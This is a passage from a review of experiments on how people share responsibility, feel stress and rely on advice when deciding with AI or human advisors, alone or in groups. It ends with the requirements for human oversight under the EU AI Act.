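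| Study | Responsibility rated | Decision | What changed | Human's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Own or another employee's | Imagined | Human partner replaced by AI | Larger share |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | Own | Made in a simulation | Human expert replaced by AI | No difference |
| Faas and colleagues | Own | Made in a simulation | Several permitted actions reduced to one | Lower |
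| Liu and Li | Fictional reviewer's | Imagined | Larger role for AI, smaller role for reviewer | Lower |
| Longin and colleagues | Fictional driver's | Imagined | Inactive assistant made active | Lower |
| Joo | Fictional team's | Imagined | Plain AI made humanlike | No difference |

An AI raised the human's responsibility in the bank studies and lowered it in the driving experiments, probably because the researchers compared the AI with different things. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a colleague, while Longin and colleagues compared an active assistant with an inactive one. This explains the results better than whether people were judging themselves or someone else, because in Nyilasy's Study 4 an AI partner had about the same effect on people's own share of responsibility as on Jo's. To take invented figures, observers might rate a driver's responsibility at 90 out of 100 when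 driving alone, 70 with an AI assistant and 60 with a human navigator. The diffusion and moral agency explanations would then both be correct.

The disagreement between the bank studies and the 2022 drone experiment is harder to resolve, because both compared an AI with a human. The slider could explain the whole disagreement, as the calculation above shows. But the drone operators had also made choices themselves, after instructions that made them ultimately responsible. Participants in the bank studies had no memory of approving a loan, so they relied on general ideas about what employees and AI systems do. Researchers could test which difference matters by asking people in the bank scenario for separate ratings, or by giving the drone operators a slider.

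Control may also explain results from other experiments. It fits Tolmeijer's finding that operators felt about equally responsible in the loop and on the loop, since both roles left every option open. Nyilasy and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the partner's control, in which people blame the AI less because it seems less free to act. On this reading, people hold responsible whoever seems to have been able to choose, so the pattern should reverse when the person has little choice. Liu and Li's last story comes close to that reversal. The AI did most of the work, the reviewer had little left to decide, and observers considered the AI more responsible.

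Diffusion therefore has the least direct support as an account of what deciders feel. None of these experiments compared how responsible people reported feeling when they decided alone and when they had an advisor. The closest case is Faas's group for whom the AI blocked none of the six actions. They felt no more responsible than people for whom it had blocked two or four, so an AI that visibly takes part in a decision does not necessarily make people feel less responsible for it.

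Repeating Faas's experiment with a human supervisor in place of the AI would distinguish between the remaining explanations. If control alone matters, people allowed only one action should feel the same drop in responsibility whether an AI or a supervisor blocked the other five. If moral agency also matters, they should feel less responsible under the supervisor, because they could blame a person.

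## Stress in decisions made with an advisor

Responsibility for a decision can be stressful, so people may turn to an advisor for relief as well as for a better answer. To test whether stress makes people rely more on an advisor, researchers must put only some participants under stress and compare how often each group follows the advice. Whether an advisor relieves stress is a separate question, which requires giving only some participants an advisor and comparing how stressed the two groups become. There is little evidence on either question, and most of it comes from experiments without a human advisor.

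### The assumed chain from delegation to relief

No published experiment appears to have compared an AI expert with a human expert and measured reliance, felt responsibility and the decision-maker's stress together, so the idea that handing over part of a decision makes people feel less responsible, and therefore less stressed, has not been tested as a whole.

Delegating a decision may make people feel less responsible for it. Hüholt and Szech's participants reported feeling less responsible when they delegated, although they may have felt that way before delegating. But people who take advice still make the decision themselves, and the drone operators felt equally responsible with either expert. In the bank studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, people took a larger share of the responsibility with an AI partner than with a colleague. If responsibility causes stress, working with the AI partner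 should be more stressful, but those studies did not measure stress.

The second link, between felt responsibility and stress, is more doubtful, because people often feel less responsible when they have less control, and losing control can be stressful. Someone who oversees a drone but is allowed only one action may feel little responsibility for a crash but still find it distressing to watch.

### Money and deadlines

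Researchers have often used money or a deadline to put pressure on people who receive AI advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. People get only about 55% of these reviews right by themselves, and the researchers chose reviews so that the AI was right on half.

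Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. The first rule paid 50 cents for every correct answer. The second also deducted 80 cents for every wrong answer. The third paid the 50 cents only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlighted words or an explanation written by ChatGPT.

The threat of losing money mostly made people use the advice less well, contrary to what Haduong and Smith expected. Relative self-reliance, how often people keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong, fell by 6% among those without an explanation and by 8% among those with a written one. Those with a written explanation also switched to correct advice 5% less often. Under the deadline, both measures fell in the two groups that saw explanations. Haduong and Smith attribute this to rushing, because participants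 spent about 20 seconds on each review instead of 30, although they could have used the full 30.

Both measures fell under the deadline, so people seem to have become worse at judging when to follow the AI. The researchers suggest that stress from the deadline made people rely more on the AI, but greater reliance alone would have led them to switch to correct advice more often, and they did so less often.

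Even this conclusion is tentative. In the researchers' regression models, pressure predicted people's accuracy but did not significantly predict either measure of reliance. Each person also provided very little data. If first answers are right 55% of the time, only about two of a person's eight reviews under each rule would count towards each measure. The researchers did not measure how stressed anyone felt.

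By contrast, payment for accuracy helped people with access to AI in the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. The results may differ because these participants could say "I don't know", whereas Haduong and Smith's participants had to call every review genuine or fake. Someone who fears a costly mistake and cannot decline to answer may have little choice but to rely on the advice.

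Few experiments vary both pressure and the type of advisor. Voorter did so by adding a time limit to the second half of the simplified money game. The limit had no significant effect on how often participants followed the advice, and it did not change how ChatGPT compared with the human advisor. But the study was small, and practice in the first half could have offset any effect of the limit.

### Stress before the advice

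Researchers can study stress apart from time pressure by making people tense first and then giving them a decision with no deadline. The best-known method of causing stress is the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people usually give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an unresponsive panel.

McGuire and Bernkopf, in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, combined this test with a task in which people learned a pattern over many rounds. Two AI partners, one reliable and one unreliable, took turns advising for ten rounds each. Stress affected reliance on the reliable partner, and payment affected it more. Both had less effect, if any, on reliance on the unreliable partner. People took longer to reject the reliable partner's advice than to accept it, and they were slowest when stressed and paid. McGuire and Bernkopf take the delay as a sign of more deliberate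 thinking, which does not fit the idea that stressed people simply accept the AI's advice.

Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026) used a milder method in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, asking 36 people to read about a COVID-19 emergency and imagine themselves in it for three minutes. They varied the severity of the events to create groups with low, medium and high stress. Participants then made choices about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to buy, and an AI called NAO recommended an option after each choice. None of the questions had a correct answer.

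The most severe story raised negative feelings and skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal. People who read it trusted the AI less, averaging 3.69 out of 7 compared with 4.66 in the low-stress group. Each group had only 12 people, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 1.6 points.

Lower trust did not lead to lower reliance, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often people switched to the AI's choice. When buying supplies for a group of people, those under high stress switched in 55% of disagreements, compared with 30% for those under low stress. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval for this difference from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of 54, so this experiment provides very little evidence about whether stress changes reliance.

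The interviews suggest a reason to look again at decisions made for others. Six of the 12 people in the high-stress group said they had paid more attention to the AI when buying for the group, and one of them said they had felt unsure and assumed that an algorithm must know better. Nobody in the low-stress group reported this. The pattern resembles the responsibility aversion that Bao and colleagues found in people deciding for a group. But Yang and colleagues drew this idea from the interviews afterwards, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

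If stress increases reliance on advisors, that could be reasonable. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski had 42 students work without an advisor on problems with objectively correct answers, once after the Trier test and once under calm conditions. Higher cortisol, a stress hormone, was associated with worse decisions and a stronger feeling of being short of time. A person whose judgement has deteriorated in this way has good reason to give more weight to an advisor who is still reliable. To identify overreliance, researchers would have to show that stressed people follow more wrong advice than their weakened judgement can justify.

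### Deferring as a way of coping

People also differ in how they usually cope with stressful decisions. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann described several coping habits, including vigilance, which is gathering and weighing information carefully, and buckpassing, which is leaving the decision to someone else. A questionnaire measures buckpassing with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me."

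Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, gave this questionnaire to 810 online volunteers, who then sorted statements about food into facts and myths. The volunteers imagined they were preparing a leaflet for a children's health organisation. For each statement, they could choose to see ChatGPT's verdict and then its explanation, both generated in advance.

People who scored higher on buckpassing were more likely to ask for the verdict, spent less time on the explanations and said they relied on the AI more. More vigilant people spent longer on the explanations. This fits the idea that some people use AI to escape the strain of deciding, and suggests that they check its reasoning less.

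Mei and colleagues found that people with a habit of deferring also defer to AI, but they did not put anyone under stress, so their study can't show that stress makes people do this. The volunteers also had no human advisor to ask. Since the questionnaire is about leaving decisions to other people, those who scored high might have deferred to a nutritionist just as readily, or more so.

### Whether an advisor calms the decider

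Yang and colleagues' experiment also gives a faint hint that AI advice may relieve stress. They used light sensors on the forehead to track blood oxygen at 19 points over the front of the brain, where activity rises with mental effort and emotion. In the high-stress group, activity increased significantly at nine points when people chose alone, but at only four when the AI advised them. In the low-stress group, the number rose from three to seven with the AI's advice.

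The researchers link the fall to lower trust and less willingness to engage with the AI. A simpler possibility is that people had less to work out, because they had already chosen an option before the AI made its recommendation. The fall could also mean that the AI calmed the stressed participants. The number of points that reach significance is an unstable measure in groups of 12.

Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, found signs that an AI partner can make people more tense. Teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality, with each member controlling one part of its movement. Ten teams had three participants each. Another 12 had two participants and "Alice", introduced as an advanced AI but secretly controlled by a trained experimenter.

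People who worked with Alice had wider pupils and blinked more than people in all-human teams, which the researchers interpret as higher arousal. They also talked less, used their controls more often and steered through fewer rings, even though Alice's controller knew the task well. Both kinds of team performed about equally on easy courses, but the all-human teams did better on harder ones. Participants came to see Alice as more helpful and trustworthy over the three sessions, but their ratings stayed below those in the all-human teams.

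Pupils widen with concentration as well as stress, and the people in Alice's teams were working their controls harder, so their arousal may not have been a sign of stress. The researchers also ran all the human teams first and the Alice teams afterwards, instead of assigning people at random. The third member differed in skill as well as name, since the human teams had another beginner and the Alice teams had an expert with a consistent routine. Two beginners may find it harder to coordinate with an expert than with another learner.

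Above all, Alice was a teammate who steered part of the spacecraft, not an advisor whose recommendation the two participants could consider and reject. Continuous coordination with a partner could be tiring in a way that a single piece of advice is not, so we cannot infer from this result how an AI advisor would affect an operator choosing where to land a drone.

### Bad news from a supposed AI physician

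The clearest comparison of stress with a human and a supposed AI comes from medicine, and its results are in the opposite direction. In *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations*, Mayer, Swysen and colleagues gave 163 healthy people bad news in a simulated consultation. Some received it from a physician, in person or by video. Others received it from a text chatbot or an animated avatar that they believed was an AI, but a human controlled both.

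These participants only received news and had no decision to make, so they could not follow or reject advice or feel responsible for a choice. The table shows their average ratings of stress and of how credible they found the situation, along with their scores on multiple-choice questions about what they had heard.

| Physician | Stress | Credibility | Multiple-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in person | 63.3 | 47.9 | 93% |
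| Human by video | 63.7 | 45.3 | 96% |
| Supposed AI, chatbot | 51.1 | 45.0 | 86% |
| Supposed AI, avatar | 53.0 | 31.9 | 94% |

People with a human physician reported more stress than those with a supposed AI (63.5 compared with 52.1, d = 0.46), the reverse of what Mayer and colleagues had predicted. The difference is reliable only when the two human formats are pooled and compared with the two AI formats, as no single format differed significantly from another.

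Cortisol in saliva gave similar but weaker evidence. It fell during the session in every group, and on a logarithmic scale it fell about one and a half times as fast with the supposed AI. The faster fall may mean that people arrived tense and calmed down sooner when they thought no human physician was involved.

People advised by the AI may have been calmer partly because they took it less seriously, but this can explain only a small part of the gap in stress. People who found the situation more credible were generally more stressed, and the avatar seemed the least credible. The researchers' regression coefficients imply that, at the same average level of credibility, people with a human physician would still have rated their stress about nine points higher, compared with 11.5 points before the adjustment.

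Mayer and colleagues suggest that people feel less judged by a machine. If so, an AI advisor might also be less stressful for a decider who is afraid of looking incompetent in front of an expert. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of talking to a machine from the effect of reading text, because no group exchanged text messages with a physician they knew to be human. People may find bad news less upsetting when they read it, whoever wrote it. The calmer conversation with the chatbot did not leave people better informed, since that group scored lowest on the multiple-choice questions.

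### An experiment that would test the chain

Researchers could fill the gap by extending the drone experiment. They would randomly assign operators to decide alone, with a human expert or with an AI expert. Both experts would give identical advice, some of it clearly wrong, and operators would choose a location before and after seeing the advice. The researchers would record heart rate throughout and ask operators how tense and how responsible they felt after each decision, before they learned the outcome. The group without an advisor is essential for testing whether either expert reduces stress, because comparing only the two experts could show just which one is less stressful.

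To find out whether stress increases reliance, the researchers would give half of each group the Trier test before the decisions. They would have to schedule the decisions for the delayed cortisol peak and take several saliva samples.

Measuring reliance, responsibility and stress in the same people would not prove that one leads to the next. Calm people might feel less responsible because they are calm. The researchers would also have to vary responsibility directly, for example by telling some operators that they must defend their choices before a review board and others that their commander will do so. If feeling less responsible lowers stress, the second group should be less stressed even with the same expert and the same advice.

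Such an experiment would need many more participants than most experiments on stress so far. If the two experts differed in their effect on stress by as much as the human and supposed AI physicians did, researchers would need about 75 operators with each expert to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect an equally large change in that difference when operators are stressed, they would need about 150 operators in each of four groups, or 600 in total, plus any who decide alone.

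## Groups that decide with an AI advisor

Juries, admissions committees and panels of doctors decide together partly because members can correct each other's mistakes. Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%). A majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any one member.

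If all three members use the same AI advisor, which is right 75% of the time, and all adopt its answer, each member's accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. The group's accuracy falls from 78.4% to 75%, because three people who repeat one answer amount to a single vote. A researcher who tested the members one at a time would conclude that the AI had helped.

The harm begins with the second person who adopts the AI's answer:

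| Members who adopt the AI's answer | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| One | 80.5% |
| Two or three | 75.0% |

If one member adopts the AI's answer, the group gains a slightly more accurate voter whose mistakes are still unrelated to the others'. When two members adopt it, the AI's answer always has a majority, so the third member's vote can't change the result. The group could do better still if everyone answered first and the group then followed the AI unless all three disagreed with it. It would be right 81.6% of the time (0.75 × (1 − 0.3³) + 0.25 × 0.7³).

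These results depend on how accurate the AI and the people are. If the AI is right more than 78.4% of the time, the group does better by always adopting its answer than by ignoring it and voting. If each person is right less than half the time, the group's vote is even less accurate than one person's answer. Members of real groups also talk, which can spread good or bad arguments, so only experiments can show whether groups catch an AI's errors.

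### Groups that followed the AI more

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 online participants to read profiles of real criminal defendants and predict whether each would reoffend within two years. Participants also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used to assess this risk. They practised on eight defendants, learned how accurate they and the program had been, and then judged six more without feedback.

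Ninety-three participants decided alone and 233 decided in 92 groups. The researchers had planned groups of three, but 43 groups became pairs when a member dropped out or stopped responding. Group members discussed each defendant in an anonymous online chat and had to agree on an answer.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 63% | 76% |
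| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Final answers correct | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups agreed with the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and they were not significantly more accurate. The signal detection calculation used earlier for the two funds gives a d′ of about 0.26 for individuals and 0.24 for groups, so both could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones, and groups were just more willing to accept either. By these figures, the extra agreement improves accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 54% of the time. COMPAS was right for about 57% of the defendants in the pool, so the extra agreement made hardly any difference to accuracy.

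Chiang and colleagues count every agreement with a wrong prediction as overreliance, although some participants would have made the same mistake without the AI. In a pilot study without the AI, people were right 47.5% of the time. A majority vote among three such people would be right about 46% of the time if their mistakes were independent, so groups that followed the AI were setting aside little knowledge of their own.

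The chat logs contain some evidence of how the AI gained influence. Each chat opened with an automated message giving the AI's prediction, and many groups began by discussing it. Some members repeated it later, and others used it to support an opinion they already held. Some groups also used it to settle disagreements. One group that could not agree about a man who had stolen a car decided to "go with the machine".

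Using an AI to settle disagreements can be sensible. In the invented example, two people who settle their disagreements by coin toss are right 70% of the time overall. Letting the AI decide instead raises this to 80.5%. That gain requires both people to have formed their opinions without the AI, whereas Chiang's participants had already read its prediction.

When groups correctly overruled the AI, their members were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.09 compared with 3.81 out of 5, adjusted p = 0.047). But groups overruled only 32% of the AI's wrong predictions, while individuals overruled 47%. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the AI's answer when everyone is unsure and reject it when one member has a strong opinion. If so, the groups were more confident because they left the doubtful cases to the AI.

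Groups may have treated Black and white defendants more equally than individuals did. Individuals were correct for 48.4% of Black defendants, 14 percentage points below their accuracy for white defendants. Groups were correct for 56.9% of Black defendants and 58.7% of white defendants. The accuracy gap was the only one of the study's three main fairness measures on which groups and individuals differed (p = 0.028), and correcting for three tests would raise the p-value to about 0.08.

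The researchers also looked at groups whose members had judged defendants differently in an earlier session, for example by weighing race or the severity of the charge in opposite ways. These 13 groups agreed with the AI 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79, but were no more accurate. A group of two counted as diverse if its members differed from each other, but a group of three counted only if every member differed from both of the others. The diverse groups therefore probably more often had only two members, and their size could explain why they agreed with the AI less.

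### Groups that followed the AI less

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found the opposite with logic puzzles. They had 46 master's students solve the puzzles in person, 22 of them alone and the rest in teams of four. Everyone first answered each puzzle privately and rated their confidence. They then saw an answer that seemed to come from a chatbot but that the researchers had written in advance. These answers were right for 13 of the 19 puzzles, including the first nine.

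Some teams saw the AI's answer and then had two minutes to discuss it. Others spent one minute agreeing on an answer without the AI, then another minute reconsidering it with the AI's advice.

| | Private answers, combined by confidence | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that saw the AI's answer first | 57.9% correct | 78.9% correct |
| Teams that talked first | 50.0% correct | 75.0% correct |
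| Individuals | Not applicable | 69.1% correct |

Teams replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one less often than individuals did. Teams that talked first did this least, but they also rejected more of the AI's correct answers. Team members' trust in the AI still rose during the experiment, another case in which trust and reliance diverged.

The evidence is limited. The paper mentions six teams, but its error counts and statistical tests imply seven, of which three saw the AI's answer first and four talked first. Each team received only six wrong answers from the AI. If teams were as accurate on those six puzzles as on the rest, all the teams together had a correct answer that they could have given up only about 22 times.

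The paper does not directly test whether teams were ultimately more accurate than individuals. Across all teams, 76.7% of final answers were correct, about 7.5 percentage points more than for individuals. The p-value for this difference would be about 0.08 even if every answer were independent, an assumption that overstates the evidence because the same people answered 19 puzzles.

In Natali and colleagues' study, teams that talked before seeing the AI's advice removed about twice as many errors in a second discussion, with the advice, as in the first. Combining the members' private answers would have produced 38 errors in 76 attempts. The first discussion reduced the errors to 32, and the second reduced them to 19. The extra minute of talking may have helped too, but these figures point against the study's conclusion that discussion with peers is the most powerful way to improve performance.

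### Why the two results differ

The experiments differed in almost every respect that could affect a group's reliance on an AI:

| | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting whether someone will reoffend | Logic puzzles |
| Discussion | Anonymous online chat | In person |
| Private answer before the advice | No | Yes |
| AI's accuracy | About 57% | 68% |
| What counts as an error caused by the AI | Agreeing with a wrong answer | Giving up a correct answer for a wrong one |

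The last row reflects the two definitions of overreliance described earlier. Only Chiang and colleagues counted mistakes that the AI confirmed, so the results may not contradict each other. Tsuchiya and Baba used defendants from the same Florida county but asked participants for an initial answer. Their participants, who decided alone with one AI, gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 27% of the cases where they could have. Individuals in Chiang's study agreed with 53% of the AI's wrong predictions. Part of that gap must come from what the two studies counted, though they also differed in other ways.

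The order of events is another likely reason. Natali's students committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so each team started with up to four separate opinions, whereas Chiang's groups saw the AI's advice from the start. In Natali's experiment, the teams that also talked before seeing the advice gave up the fewest correct answers, which fits this explanation. But one arrangement had only three teams and the other four, so a single unusual team could have produced the pattern.

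The task may matter because a person who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, while nobody can prove that a defendant will reoffend. One member who solved the puzzle could therefore keep the team from choosing a wrong answer. In the teams that talked first, however, a minute of discussion raised accuracy only from 50% to 58%, so members either did not often have a convincing proof or had too little time to explain it.

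A better AI should make people rely on it more, and Natali's AI was more accurate and was right on the first nine puzzles. But that would affect individuals as well as teams, so it does not readily explain why teams relied on the AI less than individuals in one experiment and more in the other. Repeating Chiang's experiment with half of the individuals and half of the groups giving a private first answer would show how much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from the order of events.

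### Who gets the credit

After the six decisions, Chiang's participants learned whether each one had been correct and used a pie chart to divide the credit or responsibility for it. People who had worked alone divided it between themselves and the AI, and group members also included their teammates.

For correct decisions, individuals gave the AI about 45% of the credit and group members gave it about 32%. Chiang and colleagues still conclude that groups gave the AI more credit, because they compare each share with an equal split, which is 50% for two parties and 33% for three. By this measure, individuals gave the AI 0.89 of an equal share and group members gave it 0.96, while the credit that participants gave themselves was lower in groups (1.01) than for individuals (1.10).

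This adjustment is reasonable for pairs, but it treats all of a person's teammates as one party. In a group of three people, an equal split that included the AI would give each 25%, so the AI's 32% would be more than an equal share. The statistical test also treats more than 1,100 ratings as independent, although each participant gave several, so the difference is less certain than its p-value of 0.002 indicates.

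When the decision was wrong, individuals and group members did not differ reliably in how much responsibility they assigned to themselves or to the AI. They assigned it on a pie chart, which, like the sliders in the bank studies, does not measure how responsible they felt.

### Panels of human and AI advisors

People may follow others because they think the others are probably right (informational influence) or because they want to fit in (normative influence). Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, tried to separate the two influences when some advisors are human and others are AI.

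Sixty people without medical training imagined that they were assistant physicians diagnosing a patient who had either appendicitis or another bowel disease. They saw one symptom and the diagnoses of one to three clinicians, each human or AI. The symptom and each clinician's diagnosis pointed to the correct disease two thirds of the time. Participants chose a disease and said how likely they were to be right.

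Because all the clues were equally accurate, it is easy to work out how much each should count. A clue that is right two thirds of the time doubles the odds of the disease it points to. One clue gives odds of 2 to 1 (67%), two that agree give 4 to 1 (80%), and three give 8 to 1 (89%). Clues that point in opposite directions cancel out. The researchers compared people's answers with this standard using a model that, apart from a slight general preference for one disease, amounts to:

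odds of appendicitis = 2^(a × symptom + b × human diagnoses + c × AI diagnoses)

Each term is the number of clues for appendicitis minus the number against it. The weights a, b and c are all 1 for someone who uses the evidence perfectly. On average, participants gave their own symptom a weight of 1.41, human diagnoses 1.00 and AI diagnoses 0.87. The difference between the weights for human and AI diagnoses is statistically reliable (p = 0.007) but small. Starting from even odds, one human diagnosis would raise a person's confidence to 67% and one AI diagnosis to 65%.

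The preference for humans was clearest when the evidence was evenly balanced. Participants chose the disease indicated by the symptom 69% of the time when one human clinician agreed with it and two AI clinicians favored the other disease, but 57% of the time when one AI clinician agreed and two human clinicians favored the other. When all the clues agreed, the type of clinician made no difference.

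Zhong and colleagues conclude that humans and AI have similar informational influence and that humans have more normative influence. Their test for similarity could rule out only a large difference, so a moderate one remains possible. They define normative influence as any extra weight people give to one of two equally accurate sources, and their second conclusion depends on that definition. Participants read made-up diagnoses from clinicians they would never meet, so they could not win anyone's approval.

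A simpler explanation is that participants did not fully believe what they were told about accuracy, as also happened in the Berlin experiments. The researchers acknowledge that people may also think of several AI clinicians as one system. Two matching answers from the same software are weaker evidence than two from separate people, so participants who discounted them may have been judging the evidence rather than showing a social preference. The instructions said that each clinician had received independent information about the patient, but participants may still have expected two AIs to reason alike.

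In a second experiment, 50 people saw three advisors of one type and one of the other, along with a chart of how accurate each was. This time human and AI diagnoses had equal weights of about 0.30. Participants followed the three advisors in about 75% of cases when the three were more accurate than the single one, and in about 32% when they were less accurate, regardless of which type was in the majority. Participants therefore considered accuracy as well as the number of advisors, which is often right. For example, three advisors who are each correct 55% of the time provide combined odds of only 1.8 to 1, while one who is correct 70% of the time provides odds of 2.3 to 1.

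The researchers suggest that the accuracy figures distracted participants from whether an advisor was human. But participants also used the evidence poorly, choosing the likelier disease 68% of the time whether its probability was 56% or 99%. Because they gave so little weight to any advice, a mild preference for human advisors would have been harder to detect.

### Several AIs that agree or disagree

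A person making a decision can also consult several AIs. Tsuchiya and Baba gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Participants predicted incomes, reoffending, and whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again.

In two of the three tasks, three AIs helped more than one did. Average accuracy in the income task rose from 70.6% with one AI to 73.7% with three, and median accuracy in the dating task rose from about 64% to 68%. Five AIs helped no more than three. If the AIs' mistakes had been independent, the majority of three would have been right 78.4% of the time, as in the opening example, and the majority of five 83.7%. But the researchers built all the AIs by the same method from the same set of cases, so the AIs probably made many of the same mistakes.

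The table shows what participants did when the majority of a three-AI panel disagreed with their first answer.

| Task | Panel | Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong | Switched when the majority was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | All three agreed | 21% | 90% |
| Income | One disagreed | 60% | 46% |
| Reoffending | All three agreed | 42% | 54% |
| Reoffending | One disagreed | 75% | 31% |
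| Dating | All three agreed | 32% | 59% |
| Dating | One disagreed | 65% | 37% |

When one AI disagreed with the other two, people were far more likely to keep their answer, whether it was correct or wrong. The disagreement made them more cautious in general, but not much better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. When the panel was unanimous in the dating task, they gave up correct answers 68% of the time and wrong answers 59% of the time.

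It can be sensible to follow a unanimous panel more readily, because AIs that all agree are more likely to be right. The researchers also did not randomize when the AIs disagreed. Disagreement was more common in difficult cases, so the difficulty of those cases could explain some of the difference between the rows.

Tsuchiya and Baba believe the panels created pressure to conform as well as providing information. Some participants said that a majority of AIs made them feel they had to go along, but average ratings of the pressure were between about 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. People who felt more pressure switched their answers more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, which could easily be chance.

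Another 88 people received advice from three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational style. They were no more accurate and no more likely to follow the advice than people who saw plain AIs. This result does not show how they would have responded to human advisors, because they knew the advisors were AIs.

### An AI as a member of the team

An AI can give every team member the same recommendation. When members know different things, it can also contribute information that the others lack. Researchers study such teams with a task called a hidden profile, in which no member can identify the best option without learning what the others know.

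Suppose three people must choose between two job candidates, Anna and Ben. Anna has six strengths and Ben has three. Every member knows all three of Ben's strengths but only two of Anna's, and each knows a different two. Each member therefore prefers Ben, although together they know enough to see that Anna is better.

Teams often fail at this task, and *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) describes three reasons. Members negotiate over the preferences they arrived with instead of exchanging facts. They spend more time on information that everyone already has, such as Ben's strengths. They also give more credence to facts that someone else can confirm, so a fact known to only one person carries less weight. Voting would not help, because all three members make the same mistake.

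The researchers gave a hidden-profile task to 81 teams, with 215 people in total. Some teams had only human members, each with part of the information. Others worked with a ChatGPT-based teammate that had all the information, and a third set worked with one that had only part of it. The researchers recorded the discussions on video and kept people's messages with the AI.

Teams whose AI had all the information made more accurate decisions than the all-human teams, but teams whose AI had only part of it did not. Zercher and colleagues report that the partially informed AI reduced the usual problems only moderately and introduced new ones, as members distrusted it and made poor use of what it told them. These explanations come from observing the teams and questioning their members in an exploratory study, so they are hypotheses for later experiments to test.

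The fully informed AI's advantage may have come from its information rather than from being an AI. A human colleague who had read every file might have helped just as much, or more if the team trusted her sooner, but none of the three sets of teams included one. The all-human teams and the teams with a partly informed AI offer a closer comparison of human and AI teammates, and the partly informed AI brought no detectable benefit.

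According to Zercher and colleagues, other teams with AI members tend to communicate and coordinate worse than all-human teams, while findings on trust and performance are mixed. Many of the studies used imagined scenarios or a person pretending to be an AI, as in the spacecraft experiment with "Alice".

### AI advice or just shared advice?

To show that groups rely too much on AI in particular, an experiment must give other groups the same advice from a human. Few of these studies have a human in the same role as the AI:

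| Study | Who decided | Source of advice | Human in the same role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Individuals and groups of two or three | One AI | No |
| Natali and colleagues | Individuals and teams of four | One scripted AI | No |
| Zhong and colleagues | Individuals | Human and AI clinicians | Yes |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | Individuals | One, three or five AIs | No |
| Zercher and colleagues | Teams | AI teammate | Only in part, as no human had all the information |

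In the one study that gave human and AI advisors the same role, people decided alone, so the greater reliance of Chiang's groups may have little to do with AI. If the first message in the chat had been a probation officer's prediction, members might have started from it, repeated it and used it to settle disagreements in the same way. They might even have deferred to it more, since an officer has experience with defendants and the groups had just seen COMPAS make mistakes.

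A human expert who joins the discussion could also affect the group differently from one whose opinion appears on a screen. Members could ask why she thinks a defendant will reoffend and discover that she had overlooked something. But she could also defend a wrong prediction persuasively, and members might hesitate to contradict her in person. COMPAS gave Chiang's groups a prediction without reasons, so they had no reasoning to question, and they could reject the prediction without offending anyone.

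## Human oversight of AI advice

When a group lets an AI settle a disagreement, people still make the final decision, but they may not have checked the AI's answer. Companies and lawmakers often rely on a human to catch an AI's mistakes before those mistakes do harm. This works only if the human notices the error, has the power and the willingness to reject the advice, and has to answer for the result.

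### What a working check requires

Noticing an error takes information and time. In Christen and colleagues' air defence scenario, the supervisor had no time to find out that the park was full of children. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a person's behalf, can produce more than anyone has time to check. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that even a non-technical employee on its own staff would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced.

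People can also leave an error in place even when they have the information to correct it. The Greek teachers, for example, could work out the fair grade but only partly corrected a harsh one. Others lack the power to intervene, like the drone overseers whose AI blocked every action but one.

A weakness at any stage of human review limits the share of AI errors that the review stops. Suppose a reviewer notices 70% of an AI's errors, is willing to object to 80% of those, and has the authority to overrule the AI in 90% of the cases where she objects. She stops about 50% of the errors (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9). Full authority would raise this only to 56%.

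Having to answer for the result can give the reviewer a reason to check more carefully, though it does not prevent errors by itself. The evidence for this is mixed. Having money at stake helped people who answered film questions with an AI, but not those who judged hotel reviews.

A good check also lets correct advice through, so the accuracy of the final decisions matters as much as the number of errors stopped.

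### The European Union's rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the Act calls automation bias. The article emphasises this risk for systems that recommend decisions to people.

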